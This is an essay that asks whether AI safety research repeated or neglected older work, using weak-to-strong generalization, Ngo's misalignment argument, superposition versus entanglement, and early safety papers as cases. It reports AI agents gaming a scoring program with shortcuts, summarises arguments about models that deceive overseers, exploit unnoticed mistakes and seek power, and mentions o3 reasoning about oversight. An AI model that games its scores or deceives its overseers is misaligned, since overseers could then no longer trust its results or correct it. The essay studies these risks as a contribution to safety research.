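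The results varied widely by task. On 22 language datasets, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest supervisor taught it. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, and almost nothing when it was very small. Students did worst on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%.

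Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also reward the student for making confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. On the language tasks, this raised the share recovered by the largest student with the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method closely resembles one that Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004, as the paper acknowledges. No method worked in every setting. The one that worked for chess used a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, which did better than one large step.

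Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to copy them. The finding was not entirely new, because researchers who train small models to imitate large ones had already noticed that networks are surprisingly bad at copying each other. Their work added a measurement of how this changes with the size of the student.

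"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" passes the test because of these measurements, not its methods. It turned a worry about future machines into an experiment that other people could repeat and improve. It is less certain whether the results apply to those machines. The large models were trained on a lot of writing by competent humans, so their training data already included examples of performance at the ceiling. A superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work. It might also copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's mistakes, because it would have learned so much about people.

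Many papers have built on the experiment. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites versions for image models and for reasoning, and one in which debate helps the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a partial theory in which the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It advises against training the student for too long because the student then starts to fit the supervisor's errors, as Burns and colleagues had seen in their own experiments.

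*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) adds the warning that a misaligned supervisor can pass its misalignment on to the student. This matters particularly to safety researchers because some of them hope to use small trusted models to supervise large ones.

The follow-up *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported in the newsletter Import AI in April 2026) gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

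The agents could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, and they used the scores, which measured the share of the gap recovered, to improve their methods. They found shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer on a set of math problems because it was often correct, which let them score well without learning anything from the supervisor. The measure that Burns and colleagues introduced had become a target, as Goodhart's law predicts. Wen and colleagues kept the math and coding tasks out of the main competition for this reason. They later tried two of the agents' ideas on those tasks. The best idea worked on both math and coding, and the other worked only on math.

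Wen and colleagues also tried one of the successful ideas on a production model at Anthropic. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion. So far, the 97% result covers only two small models and a few datasets.

Noise modeling, the idea that they took to production, had recovered 78% of the gap in the competition. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. Burns and colleagues had listed it among the methods of the older literature. The agents' success with it suggests that the older field still had useful results, even for researchers who had cited it properly.

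### An old argument in the vocabulary of training

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper is a harder case because it restates an argument and reports no experiments of its own. Ngo wrote the first version alone in 2022, for readers who knew machine learning. He complained that earlier writers had mostly presented the danger of misaligned AI as abstract principles, and he wanted to show step by step how ordinary training could produce harmful goals.

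His account has three phases. At first, people reward a network imperfectly, so it learns a mixture of wanted and unwanted goals. Later it learns enough about its own situation to understand how people train and test it, and can exploit mistakes it expects nobody to notice. Finally it becomes so capable that human supervision stops working, and its behavior depends on how it extends the goals it has learned to new situations.

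Ngo openly borrowed most of the parts of his argument. He took the term "situational awareness" and the approach of walking through an imagined training process from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Bostrom supplied the claim that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and Hubinger and colleagues supplied the idea of a deceptively aligned model.

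The restatement made some of these claims easier to check. Earlier arguments often began with an AI that simply had a goal. Ngo defined goals by how a network chooses its actions, and contrasted pursuing them with following learned habits. Researchers can look for evidence of either inside a network, though they need better tools to determine which one it is doing.

He also predicted that if a model seemed less deceptive as training went on, researchers might not be able to tell whether it had become more obedient or just more careful. Researchers have since run into this difficulty, and the o3 results fit his prediction closely. But anyone who had read Hubinger and colleagues could have predicted much the same thing, so this part of the paper passes the test only narrowly.

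A bolder prediction has less support. Ngo argued that once models understood their training, dishonest strategies would consistently earn more reward than honest ones, and training would gradually weaken the models' honesty. OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about oversight as training progressed, but its misbehavior did not clearly increase in one of the tests that the company's researchers studied closely.

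According to the essay *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a second-hand account that doesn't name the conference, reviewers liked the paper but the chair refused to accept it because it was "too speculative". Ngo and colleagues eventually published it at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, where they described it as a position paper.

If the essay's account is right, the chair objected to the lack of evidence, not to a lack of new ideas. A restatement without evidence can still contribute a new prediction, even if nobody can test it yet and it later fails. Ngo and colleagues answered the complaint about evidence in a 2025 revision, which adds more direct experimental results published up to early that year. These results strengthen the argument, but the credit for them belongs to the researchers who ran the experiments.

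### Where the restatement adds nothing

The essay otherwise praises the paper but complains that the section on power-seeking opens by "rehashing a familiar point". The complaint is fair, because Bostrom had argued in 2012 that money, technology and survival are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek them. By 2021, other researchers had expressed a version of this claim mathematically. Ngo repeated it for systems trained by deep learning, but the argument applies equally to any capable planner, however it was built.

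This part therefore fails the test and should not count as a result about deep learning. Ngo properly credited earlier work, citing Bostrom and the later mathematics, and a paper for newcomers has to include some familiar material.

A result about deep learning was badly needed here because Bostrom's argument depends on how ambitious the system's goals are. The essay gives the example of a man who wants to be a good father. He needs some money to look after his children, but that goal gives him no reason to want unlimited wealth. An AI with similarly modest goals might seek a little power and then stop.

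The paper's main reason for expecting more ambitious goals is an analogy with people, who evolved to seek their neighbors' approval and now sometimes seek worldwide fame. The essay objects that human evolution is a single example. Ngo and colleagues also point out that companies may deliberately train systems for large tasks such as running a business. But a competent chief executive doesn't necessarily want to take over the world. To add something to Bostrom's argument, a restatement would have to identify which kinds of training produce goals without a natural stopping point, and give researchers a way to detect such goals in a network.

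## What it costs to read a field that uses other words

Researchers who restate an old idea have usually read about it somewhere. For those who have not, the translation-cost reply is that finding and using the older work would have taken too much effort.

A researcher who wants to use older work from another field first has to find it, which is difficult if she doesn't know the field's terms. She then has to learn enough of the field to judge whether the work is sound and relevant. Finally, she has to check that the result applies to her own problem. An economist's formula for the best bonus, for example, may not apply to a neural network, which isn't motivated by pay.

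### When a search is worth the trouble

A simple rule is to search another field if the chance of finding a usable result, multiplied by the time it would save, exceeds the total time that searching and reading would take. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that another field has a result that would save it 240 hours. The expected saving is 24 hours, so the team should search if the work would take 20 hours, but run its own experiment if it would take 40.

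The team can also stop early, so the average search takes less time than a complete one. Suppose finding takes 8 hours, judging takes 16 and checking takes 16, so a complete search takes 40. The team judges a paper only if it finds a promising one, which happens in 40% of searches, and checks the result only if the paper still looks good, which happens in 20% of all searches. The average search then takes 8 + 0.4 × 16 + 0.2 × 16 = 17.6 hours. That is less than 24, so the team should at least start looking.

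The rule's weak point is the 10% estimate. A team that has never read the other field has little basis for it, and will probably guess too low if its colleagues haven't read the field either. An hour's conversation with a specialist may be the quickest way to improve the guess. The rule also leaves out a search's benefits to other people. If the team cites an earlier paper, that paper's author gets credit and readers can follow the citation to the other field, but neither saves the team any time.

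A search that isn't worthwhile for one group can be worthwhile for several. Suppose ten groups work on the same problem, a search takes 40 hours on average even with early stopping, and the result would be worth 24 hours on average to each group. No group should search for its own benefit alone. But one search could serve all ten, which would make it worth 240 hours, so the groups should want one of them to do it. If they split the 40 hours equally, each spends 4 hours on something worth 24. Without such an arrangement, each group waits for another to go first. Academic fields partly solve this problem with survey articles, which earn their authors citations, and a funder could also pay somebody to search.

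So the time it takes to translate older work is a better excuse for a single paper than for a whole field. Each of the ten groups may be right not to search, but together they give up a net gain of 200 hours.

### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and entanglement

Casper's longest example of a harmful split is about how networks store concepts. Researchers who look inside networks would like each neuron to stand for one concept, such as camels, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, adds the condition that changing the neuron's activity must affect the model's behavior for each of those concepts.

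*Superposition* is the hypothesis that such neurons exist because a network represents more features than it has dimensions (roughly, more concepts than neurons), so the concepts have to share neurons.

*Entanglement* is the older term in machine learning. Researchers never agreed on a single definition, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual intuition that a change in one underlying factor, such as the color of a car, changes only one part of a disentangled representation but several parts of an entangled one. *Distributed coding* comes from neuroscience, and Casper cites a 1989 paper that used the term for packing more concepts into a code than it has dimensions.

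Two invented networks, each with two neurons, show where the terms come apart. The table gives the activity of both neurons for each photo.

| Photo shows | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| A camel | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| A submarine | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A camel and a submarine | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A piano | Not represented | 1, 1 |

In network A, both neurons respond to both concepts, so they are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But there is no superposition, because the network has two neurons for two concepts, and anyone who knows the code can always work out what is in the photo. Network B does have superposition, because it fits three concepts into two neurons. As a result, a piano gets the same code as a camel beside a submarine. Camels and submarines rarely appear in the same photo, so the network can treat this code as a piano and nearly always be right.

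Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same distinction with an example from neuroscience. Suppose a group of neurons has to represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colors. Eight neurons could do this, with one for each shape and one for each color. Four neurons could also do it, with a binary code that gives each item its own pattern of on and off. Neuroscientists have called both codes "distributed", but only the second resembles superposition. Elhage and colleagues also point out that every neuron can take part in representing every input without any superposition.

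Even the two newer terms, "polysemanticity" and "superposition," don't mean the same thing. According to Barez and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

The closest match to "polysemantic" in the older literature may be modularity, one of six measures of disentanglement that Locatello and colleagues compared. It tests whether each unit of a representation depends on at most one factor, which is nearly a test for polysemantic units. Modularity was also the only one of the six that did not agree with the others, so the older field also used "disentanglement" for several ideas.

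Casper's heading equates polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement. That is too strong, because network A is entangled without superposition. His claim that the older work came first is better supported, since other researchers had already studied representations that mix several factors in one unit.

### What the split cost

According to Casper, "entanglement" entered deep learning with a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and by 2022 the literature was large enough for a survey. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote about "polysemantic" neurons in 2020, when "entanglement" was a much more standard term. They mentioned the older work but cited none of it, although Casper believes they knew about it. He credits Elhage and colleagues with a much more thorough discussion two years later.

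Casper thinks the split confused newer researchers, isolated them from one another and led to redundant work. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him too. His most specific example is a 2022 method from safety researchers that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that fewer of them respond at once. Such competition was an old remedy for entanglement, and AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had used a version of it. Casper complained that the 2022 paper hardly discussed this earlier work and so made its method look newer than it was. He didn't estimate how much time researchers had wasted.

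He also unintentionally gave some evidence for the defense. After listing several terms for similar ideas, he wrote that he didn't know how many more there were and didn't much care to find out. Even a critic who wanted the connections made had decided a complete search wasn't worth his time.

To show that the split did real damage, a critic would have to name an older result that safety researchers needed. The best candidate is a theorem by Locatello and colleagues, which also shows how much work checking takes. Suppose two independent features each follow a bell curve of the same width. Their sum and difference are then also independent and, after rescaling, follow the same bell curves. Someone with only the data can't tell whether the world uses the original pair or the mixed pair. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any set of independent features with a probability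 density, because infinitely many thoroughly mixed versions would produce exactly the same data. A method can therefore find the right features without labels only by assuming something about them.

Sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers use to undo superposition, may avoid this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the first network's activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The theorem does not directly apply to features that are exactly zero most of the time, as a camel feature would be for most photos, because such features have no probability density. Sparsity is also the kind of assumption that the theorem shows is needed. If camels and submarines each appear in 1% of photos, their sum and difference are each active in about 2%, so a preference for rarely active features counts against the mixtures.

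A researcher who read the theorem but skipped the checking might have given up on sparse autoencoders, a promising method. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), whose title combines both vocabularies, reports that they mostly recovered the right features in tests on small networks where those features were known.

The experimental half of Locatello and colleagues' paper carries over more easily. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Barez and colleagues now list the instability of features across random starting points among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. The older experiments gave researchers a good reason to train several autoencoders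 and compare them, and reading the paper would have taken only an afternoon.

Elhage and colleagues did do the work of checking when they borrowed from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. By a standard result in that field, recovering *n* numbers, *k* of them nonzero, takes a number of measurements proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). If the numbers are a network's features and the measurements are its dimensions, then for a fixed *k* the number of features that fit could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

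But in their model each feature has its own chance of being active, so *k* grows along with *n*. With that correction, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The corrected formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time, with both figures multiplied by an unknown constant. Elhage and colleagues welcomed this as good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, while a hasty reader of the older field would have come away with the opposite impression.

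### Two names for one subject

A reader of Casper's post replied that separate groups often study the same idea under different names, and that this can be useful. The groups may help each other because they see the idea slightly differently, and different names can keep different interpretations apart. He added that academics always complain about missing citations, and that a determined critic could find a precedent for almost any paper.

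He then distinguished two situations. In the first, groups within a larger community use different terms but can still learn from each other, which he considered normal. In the second, a group uses different terms because it has cut itself off, which causes confusion or waste. He agreed that the second would be bad, but thought at least some of Casper's points were consistent with the first. To show harm, he said, Casper would have to name a paper that claimed something as new and an older paper that had already done it. He doubted that anyone writing about "entanglement" had published the same points and experiments as the work on superposition.

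The reader was right to ask for pairs of papers. Casper's strongest pair, on methods that make neurons compete, shows that the later paper neglected a precedent, but not that it repeated an experiment. The new names are also useful, because "superposition" refers to a specific hypothesis and "entanglement" does not. But two names help readers compare two perspectives only if somebody tells them that the other name exists. Elhage and colleagues did so in 2022. Olah and colleagues could have done so in 2020 with one citation, which would have taken almost no effort if they knew the older work, as Casper believes they did.

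The developers of causal scrubbing already knew the work on causal abstraction and thought it was importantly different from their own. The effort of finding and judging work that uses other words can't excuse their failure to cite it, because they had already made that effort.

They were right that the methods differ. Suppose researchers think that a network adds three digits by adding the first two and then the third. To test this with causal abstraction, they could run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replace its internal record of the first sum with the record from a run where that sum was 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 12. With causal scrubbing, they would instead use the record from a run where the first two digits were 0 and 3. Those digits also add up to 3, so if the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before.

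*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares these two methods with a third and shows that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. This comparison is more useful than a citation would have been. Still, readers could have learned from a sentence in the original post that there was something to compare, and one of them would not have had to raise it in the comments.

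### When a keyword search is enough

The exchange about mice under *Alignment Gaps* concerns how much searching anyone can reasonably demand. The reader who made the comparison thought psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, and perhaps a few of its highlights, but he didn't think every paper needed a paragraph about mice. He likewise saw nothing wrong with a paper on deep networks that leaves out methods for explaining decision trees. He was less sure about research on human preferences, because he saw it as closer to engineering, where readers benefit from a comparison with earlier attempts at the same problem.

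The author's answer was a quick search on similar keywords, which takes very little effort. He also conceded that only people who work deeply on preferences need to read the textbook he had recommended.

A quick search works if the two fields share ordinary words. Someone designing a debate between AI systems could have searched for "argument" and "dialogue" and had a fair chance of finding the research on formal dialogue games. But a search for "superposition" would probably turn up a lot of quantum physics before anything on entangled representations, and "entanglement" would hardly help because it is also a physics term. A quick search therefore fails when the older work is hardest to find, because a researcher has to know the other field's words to choose similar search terms.

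Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched three academic databases for *Unboxing the Black Box*, their review of mechanistic interpretability. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" also returned papers on other kinds of mechanisms from biology, physics and engineering. Adding "neural networks" removed those papers but also excluded relevant work that didn't use the term. The databases didn't cover the blogs and forums where much of the research had appeared. The reviewers knew the subject and were trying to find everything, so a newcomer with only an afternoon to search would presumably miss more.

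### How two groups came to study the same models

The word "mechanistic" is a poor search term partly because of its history, which *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) covers from the older community's perspective. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of what language models learn since about 2016, and the workshop they started in 2018 quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish his search for algorithms inside the network from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a decision. The approach was new to people who studied images, but in 2021 the research program moved to language models, where others had been pursuing much the same aim for years.

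Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all in case it sped up dangerous AI. As a result, many language researchers didn't know the new community existed. Popular introductory guides often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

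Saphra and Wiegreffe found that "mechanistic" has four meanings. It can refer to research that identifies causes inside a network, any research on a network's insides, work by members of the new community, or all interpretability research. When the word describes who wrote a paper, readers can learn little from it about the paper's contents. For example, in a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique as not mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

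The older community had also learned from its mistakes, including mistakes with probes, which it used to test, for example, whether a network registers that a word is a noun. By 2019 language researchers had found that, without proper controls, a probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms also apply to recent work with probes and sparse autoencoders. A team that knew about these criticisms could have added an untrained network as a comparison, which takes little effort.

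The reply that older work was hard to read because it used other words is weak in this case. Both groups wrote about neurons, attention and probes, and the older papers were in the proceedings of large public conferences. A newcomer had to learn where to look but had few new words to learn. Language researchers would have had more trouble finding the safety work, since some of it was in forum posts that academic databases don't list.

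The two communities have since moved closer together. Many language researchers adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because it attracted students and grant money. Casper and the causal abstraction researcher Atticus Geiger co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with colleagues of Olah's at Anthropic. Later that year, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the field's next five years. The guests did not all share the hosts' priorities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for the meeting, Potts (2025) advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

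The survey by Barez and colleagues describes scattered communities converging under one term and traces sparse autoencoders back to research from the 1990s. Its authors include Saphra and Yoshua Bengio. Casper credits Bengio's 2012 paper with bringing "entanglement" into deep learning, but the survey uses "superposition". People were evidently able to read work that used other terms once enough of them had a reason to, though it took them several years.

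### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The interpretability researchers were bound to meet eventually, because they were studying the same models. Researchers in fields with less in common can go longer without discovering each other's work. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two medical literatures that almost never cited each other. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Papers on the condition reported that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily, and papers on fish oil reported that it reduced both viscosity and clumping. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which apparently nobody had proposed in print.

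A small controlled trial published in 1989 supported him, at least partly. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no known cause, but not in patients who had it because of another disease. Because the trial compared fish oil with olive oil, it measured a benefit that people had been missing while the two literatures were unconnected.

For the cost rule, Swanson's case is evidence about the value of a usable result but not about the chance of finding one. People remember this pair of literatures because it led to a usable result, but that doesn't show how many other pairs a researcher would have to read before finding the next. Checking a result can also take more than reading. Swanson could find and judge the papers at his desk, but somebody still had to give fish oil to patients.

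### Whether AI search has made the excuse obsolete

Language models can match a description of a problem with work that uses different words, so they should make relevant work easier to find. In the best-known demonstration, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open on a website run by Thomas Bloom. An OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved the problems, but Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The episode is still good evidence that models can help with literature search, because Bloom, a specialist who kept a public list of the problems, had missed those papers.

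In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used their Gemini model to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They reported answers to 13, of which 8 were already in the literature and 5 seemed to be new. The researchers warned that an AI system may reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying the source. A researcher who relies on such a system could repeat earlier work without knowing it, and the claim about missing credit would apply to her too.

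LitSearch, a 2024 test with about 600 realistic requests for machine learning papers, compared systems that match texts by meaning with a standard keyword method. When each system could return five papers, the share of the right papers found was about 25 percentage points higher for the best meaning-based systems than for the keyword method. But all the requests concerned machine learning and language research, so the test provides little evidence about searches from one field for relevant work in another.

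Erdős problems are also unusually easy to search for. A mathematician can state one exactly and recognize a solution when she sees it. It was harder to look up whether superposition is entanglement, because no published paper contained the answer, and the answer depends on the definition of entanglement. Swanson's discovery was harder still to look up, since neither literature contained it.

Even with better search, a team still has to judge the papers it finds. In the earlier example, looking for papers took 8 hours. If an AI system does it in 1 hour and nothing else changes, the average total time per search falls from 17.6 hours to 10.6. But suppose the system returns a promising paper in 80% of searches instead of 40%, and the extra papers are all useless. The team then spends an average of 12.8 hours judging papers instead of 6.4, and the average total is 17 hours, almost as long as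 before. To save much time in that case, the system would also have to help the team read the papers.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is now a weaker defense for missing older work. Researchers writing in 2020 could reasonably say that they hadn't known what to search for. A researcher today can describe her problem to a language model in plain words and ask which fields have worked on it. If she doesn't, the vocabulary is a poor excuse, though she may still need a specialist to tell her whether a result applies.

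## Early AI safety papers that cited older fields

The citation reply is that early AI safety papers credited and used older fields. Anyone can check this by reading the papers, but a long reference list isn't enough to confirm it, because authors use older fields in three ways.

An author may name an older field as an ancestor, acknowledging that others have worked on something similar. An author may also borrow the field's vocabulary, for example by writing "Goodhart's law" instead of describing the problem from scratch. Or an author may import a result or method that the argument depends on. One way to recognize an import is to check whether removing it would leave a conclusion unsupported. Naming an ancestor gives credit, and so does borrowing a term if the author cites its source, but only an import shows that the author used the older field's findings.

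### What two reference lists contain

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) listed research questions in support of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues chose five problems they thought were ready for experiments, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over vases.

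The table counts each numbered reference once, by the subject of the cited work. Many cases are borderline, so the figures are approximate.

| Subject of the cited work | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and econometrics | 11 | 11 |
| Law, ethics and policy | 13 | 3 |
| Verification, control and operations research | 9 | 12 |
| Security and software | 7 | 0 |
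| Statistics | 0 | 8 |
| Other fields outside AI | 8 | 0 |
| AI safety and the future of AI | 24 | 26 |
| Other AI and machine learning | 13 | 110 |
| Total | 85 | 170 |

By this count, 56% of the references in the first paper and 20% in the second come from outside AI. The first figure would fall to 49% if six references on verifying neural networks and on using machine learning for security were counted as AI.

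Counts of this kind can also overstate how much a paper draws on older work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers, but one of them is a video of somebody running their own code inside a Super Mario game. Another is a chapter from a handbook of economic sociology, which the 2016 paper cites for a statistical technique. The citation is probably a mistake, but the chapter still counts as one of the 11 works on economics.

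Russell and colleagues cite economists mainly on automation, unemployment and basic income, while Amodei and colleagues cite them mainly for statistical methods. Of the 22 economics references in the two papers, only Goodhart's is about what happens to a measure when people use it as a target. Neither paper cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 theory of agents who neglect whatever their reward leaves out.

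Missing the economics works closest to its subject weakens the paper's defense, even though it cites 11 others from the field. Amodei and colleagues explained that they took a more exploratory approach to reward hacking and side effects, "where less prior work exists". That was true of machine learning, but economists had already studied closely related problems.

### Ancestors, borrowed words and imports

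Amodei and colleagues praise earlier work by engineers who formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, but add that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. Russell and colleagues call adaptive control theory "highly relevant" but say that it faces the same difficulties as their own subject. Both groups direct readers to older work without changing their own arguments.

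Both papers borrow the term "Goodhart's law". Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart and give the example of a robot that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, so it pours bleach down the drain. Russell and colleagues mention the law without citing him. Amodei and colleagues also call harmful side effects "negative externalities", an economics term for harm to people outside a transaction, but cite no economist for it.

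Russell and colleagues borrow the distinction between verification and validity from software engineering. Verification means checking whether a system meets its formal requirements, and validity concerns whether meeting them gives people what they want. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. A mathematical proof that an AI system meets its requirements would therefore not be enough to make it safe.

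Russell and colleagues also use a result from logic to explain why ordinary verification methods may not extend to AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI system might try to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound before switching over, but if the successor reasons with equally powerful rules, Gödel's result rules out the obvious way of doing so.

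*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests using methods from econometrics to tell when a model is doing badly on new, unlabeled data. These methods would estimate the model's errors while making assumptions about only part of how the data arise. The paper cites earlier work, including a 1979 statistics paper on the error rates of observers.

A simple example shows how to measure errors without an answer key. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each does better than chance and is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. For each model, let *c* be twice its accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two models agree on a fraction (1 + *c*₁*c*₂)/2 of the questions.

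If the first and second models agree on 74% of the questions, then *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.48. If the first and third agree on 66% and the second and third on 62%, then *c*₁*c*₃ is 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ is 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and the first model is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

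The method relies heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the first two models are copies of each other, each right 80% of the time, and the third is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree, so the calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and the third model's at 62%. Anyone who applies the method to AI systems therefore has to check whether the systems make the same mistakes.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that methods based on partial assumptions were still undeveloped in machine learning and might not scale to complicated tasks. Outside work made up a small share of their references, but they used it more than the percentages suggest.

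### Four strategies from safety engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) started from a general definition of safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty is what remains when they aren't, for example because a hospital's new patients differ from its old ones in ways nobody has recorded.

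Standard training minimizes a model's average error on its training data. Varshney argued that this addresses risk but not uncertainty, since later cases may be unlike any in the data. His criticism depends on the older field's definition, so he did more than cite that field.

He also took four strategies from a 2008 article by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

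| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Using models that people can understand, and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Building a structure to bear more than its expected load | Limiting how badly a model can do in the worst conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Letting a model decline to answer, so that a person decides |
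| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Software that guides its operators, and open code and data |

Safety reserves can change which model a hospital should choose. Suppose the best possible model would misread 2% of scans from an old type of machine and 10% from a new type. Model X misreads 2% and 30% respectively, and model Y misreads 5% and 14%. If 95% of scans come from old machines, X has the lower average error, at 3.4% against about 5.5% for Y. But X can fall 20 percentage points short of the best possible model, while Y never falls more than 4 points short. A hospital that doesn't know which machines it will have should therefore prefer Y, although Y will make more mistakes if the old machines stay.

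An engineer who builds a bridge to bear three times its expected load also protects it against loads she never thought of, but the corresponding formula protects a model only against the conditions its designer includes.

Machine learning already had a counterpart to the fuse, called the "reject option". A model with this option usually declines to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney warned, citing earlier machine learning research, that this doesn't work for unusual cases. A loan applicant unlike anyone in the training data may land far from the boundary, so the model will seem certain even though it has almost no relevant data. He recommended always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

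The four strategies thus mainly organize techniques that machine learning researchers already had. They also don't account for a system that works against its safeguards. A dead man's switch, for example, stops a train when the driver lets go, and the train does nothing to prevent it. Varshney's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) extended the scheme to more applications but kept the same four categories. Neither his definition nor his strategies draw on fault trees or on Leveson's work on control, so the paper doesn't explain how engineers find hazards.

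### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would set out what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long known that people can rarely write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete agreement leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

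People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, or because covering a remote possibility would cost more than it is worth. They also leave out terms that depend on facts a court could not verify, even when those facts matter to both sides. The parties may leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or trusting a judge to fill it sensibly. And someone may avoid raising a risk because mentioning it would reveal what she knows.

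Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched most of these reasons to flaws in the rewards that designers give AI systems. A designer may not think of the vase, or may not have time to cover every object in the room. She may want a car to drive considerately but have no way to turn this into a reward. She may also plan to correct the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded that the reasons involving bargaining fit less well, because designers don't negotiate with a machine over its reward.

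"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concluded that flawed rewards are normal and mostly unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete reward works best. Designers who expect gaps will also plan how the system should behave in situations the reward doesn't cover, rather than treating each flaw as an oversight and only adding more terms to the reward.

The paper borrows several specific results. One is Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that it can be better not to reward an easily measured task. Another comes from a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a well-informed boss discourages an employee from finding things out. For example, a robot might be able to study a building before choosing a route, losing 4 points by studying and gaining 6 by using the better route. If its supervisor knows enough to overrule it and does so half the time, the robot expects to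 gain only 3 points, less than the 4 it would lose, so it doesn't study. If the supervisor stays uninformed and so leaves the choice to the robot, the robot studies.

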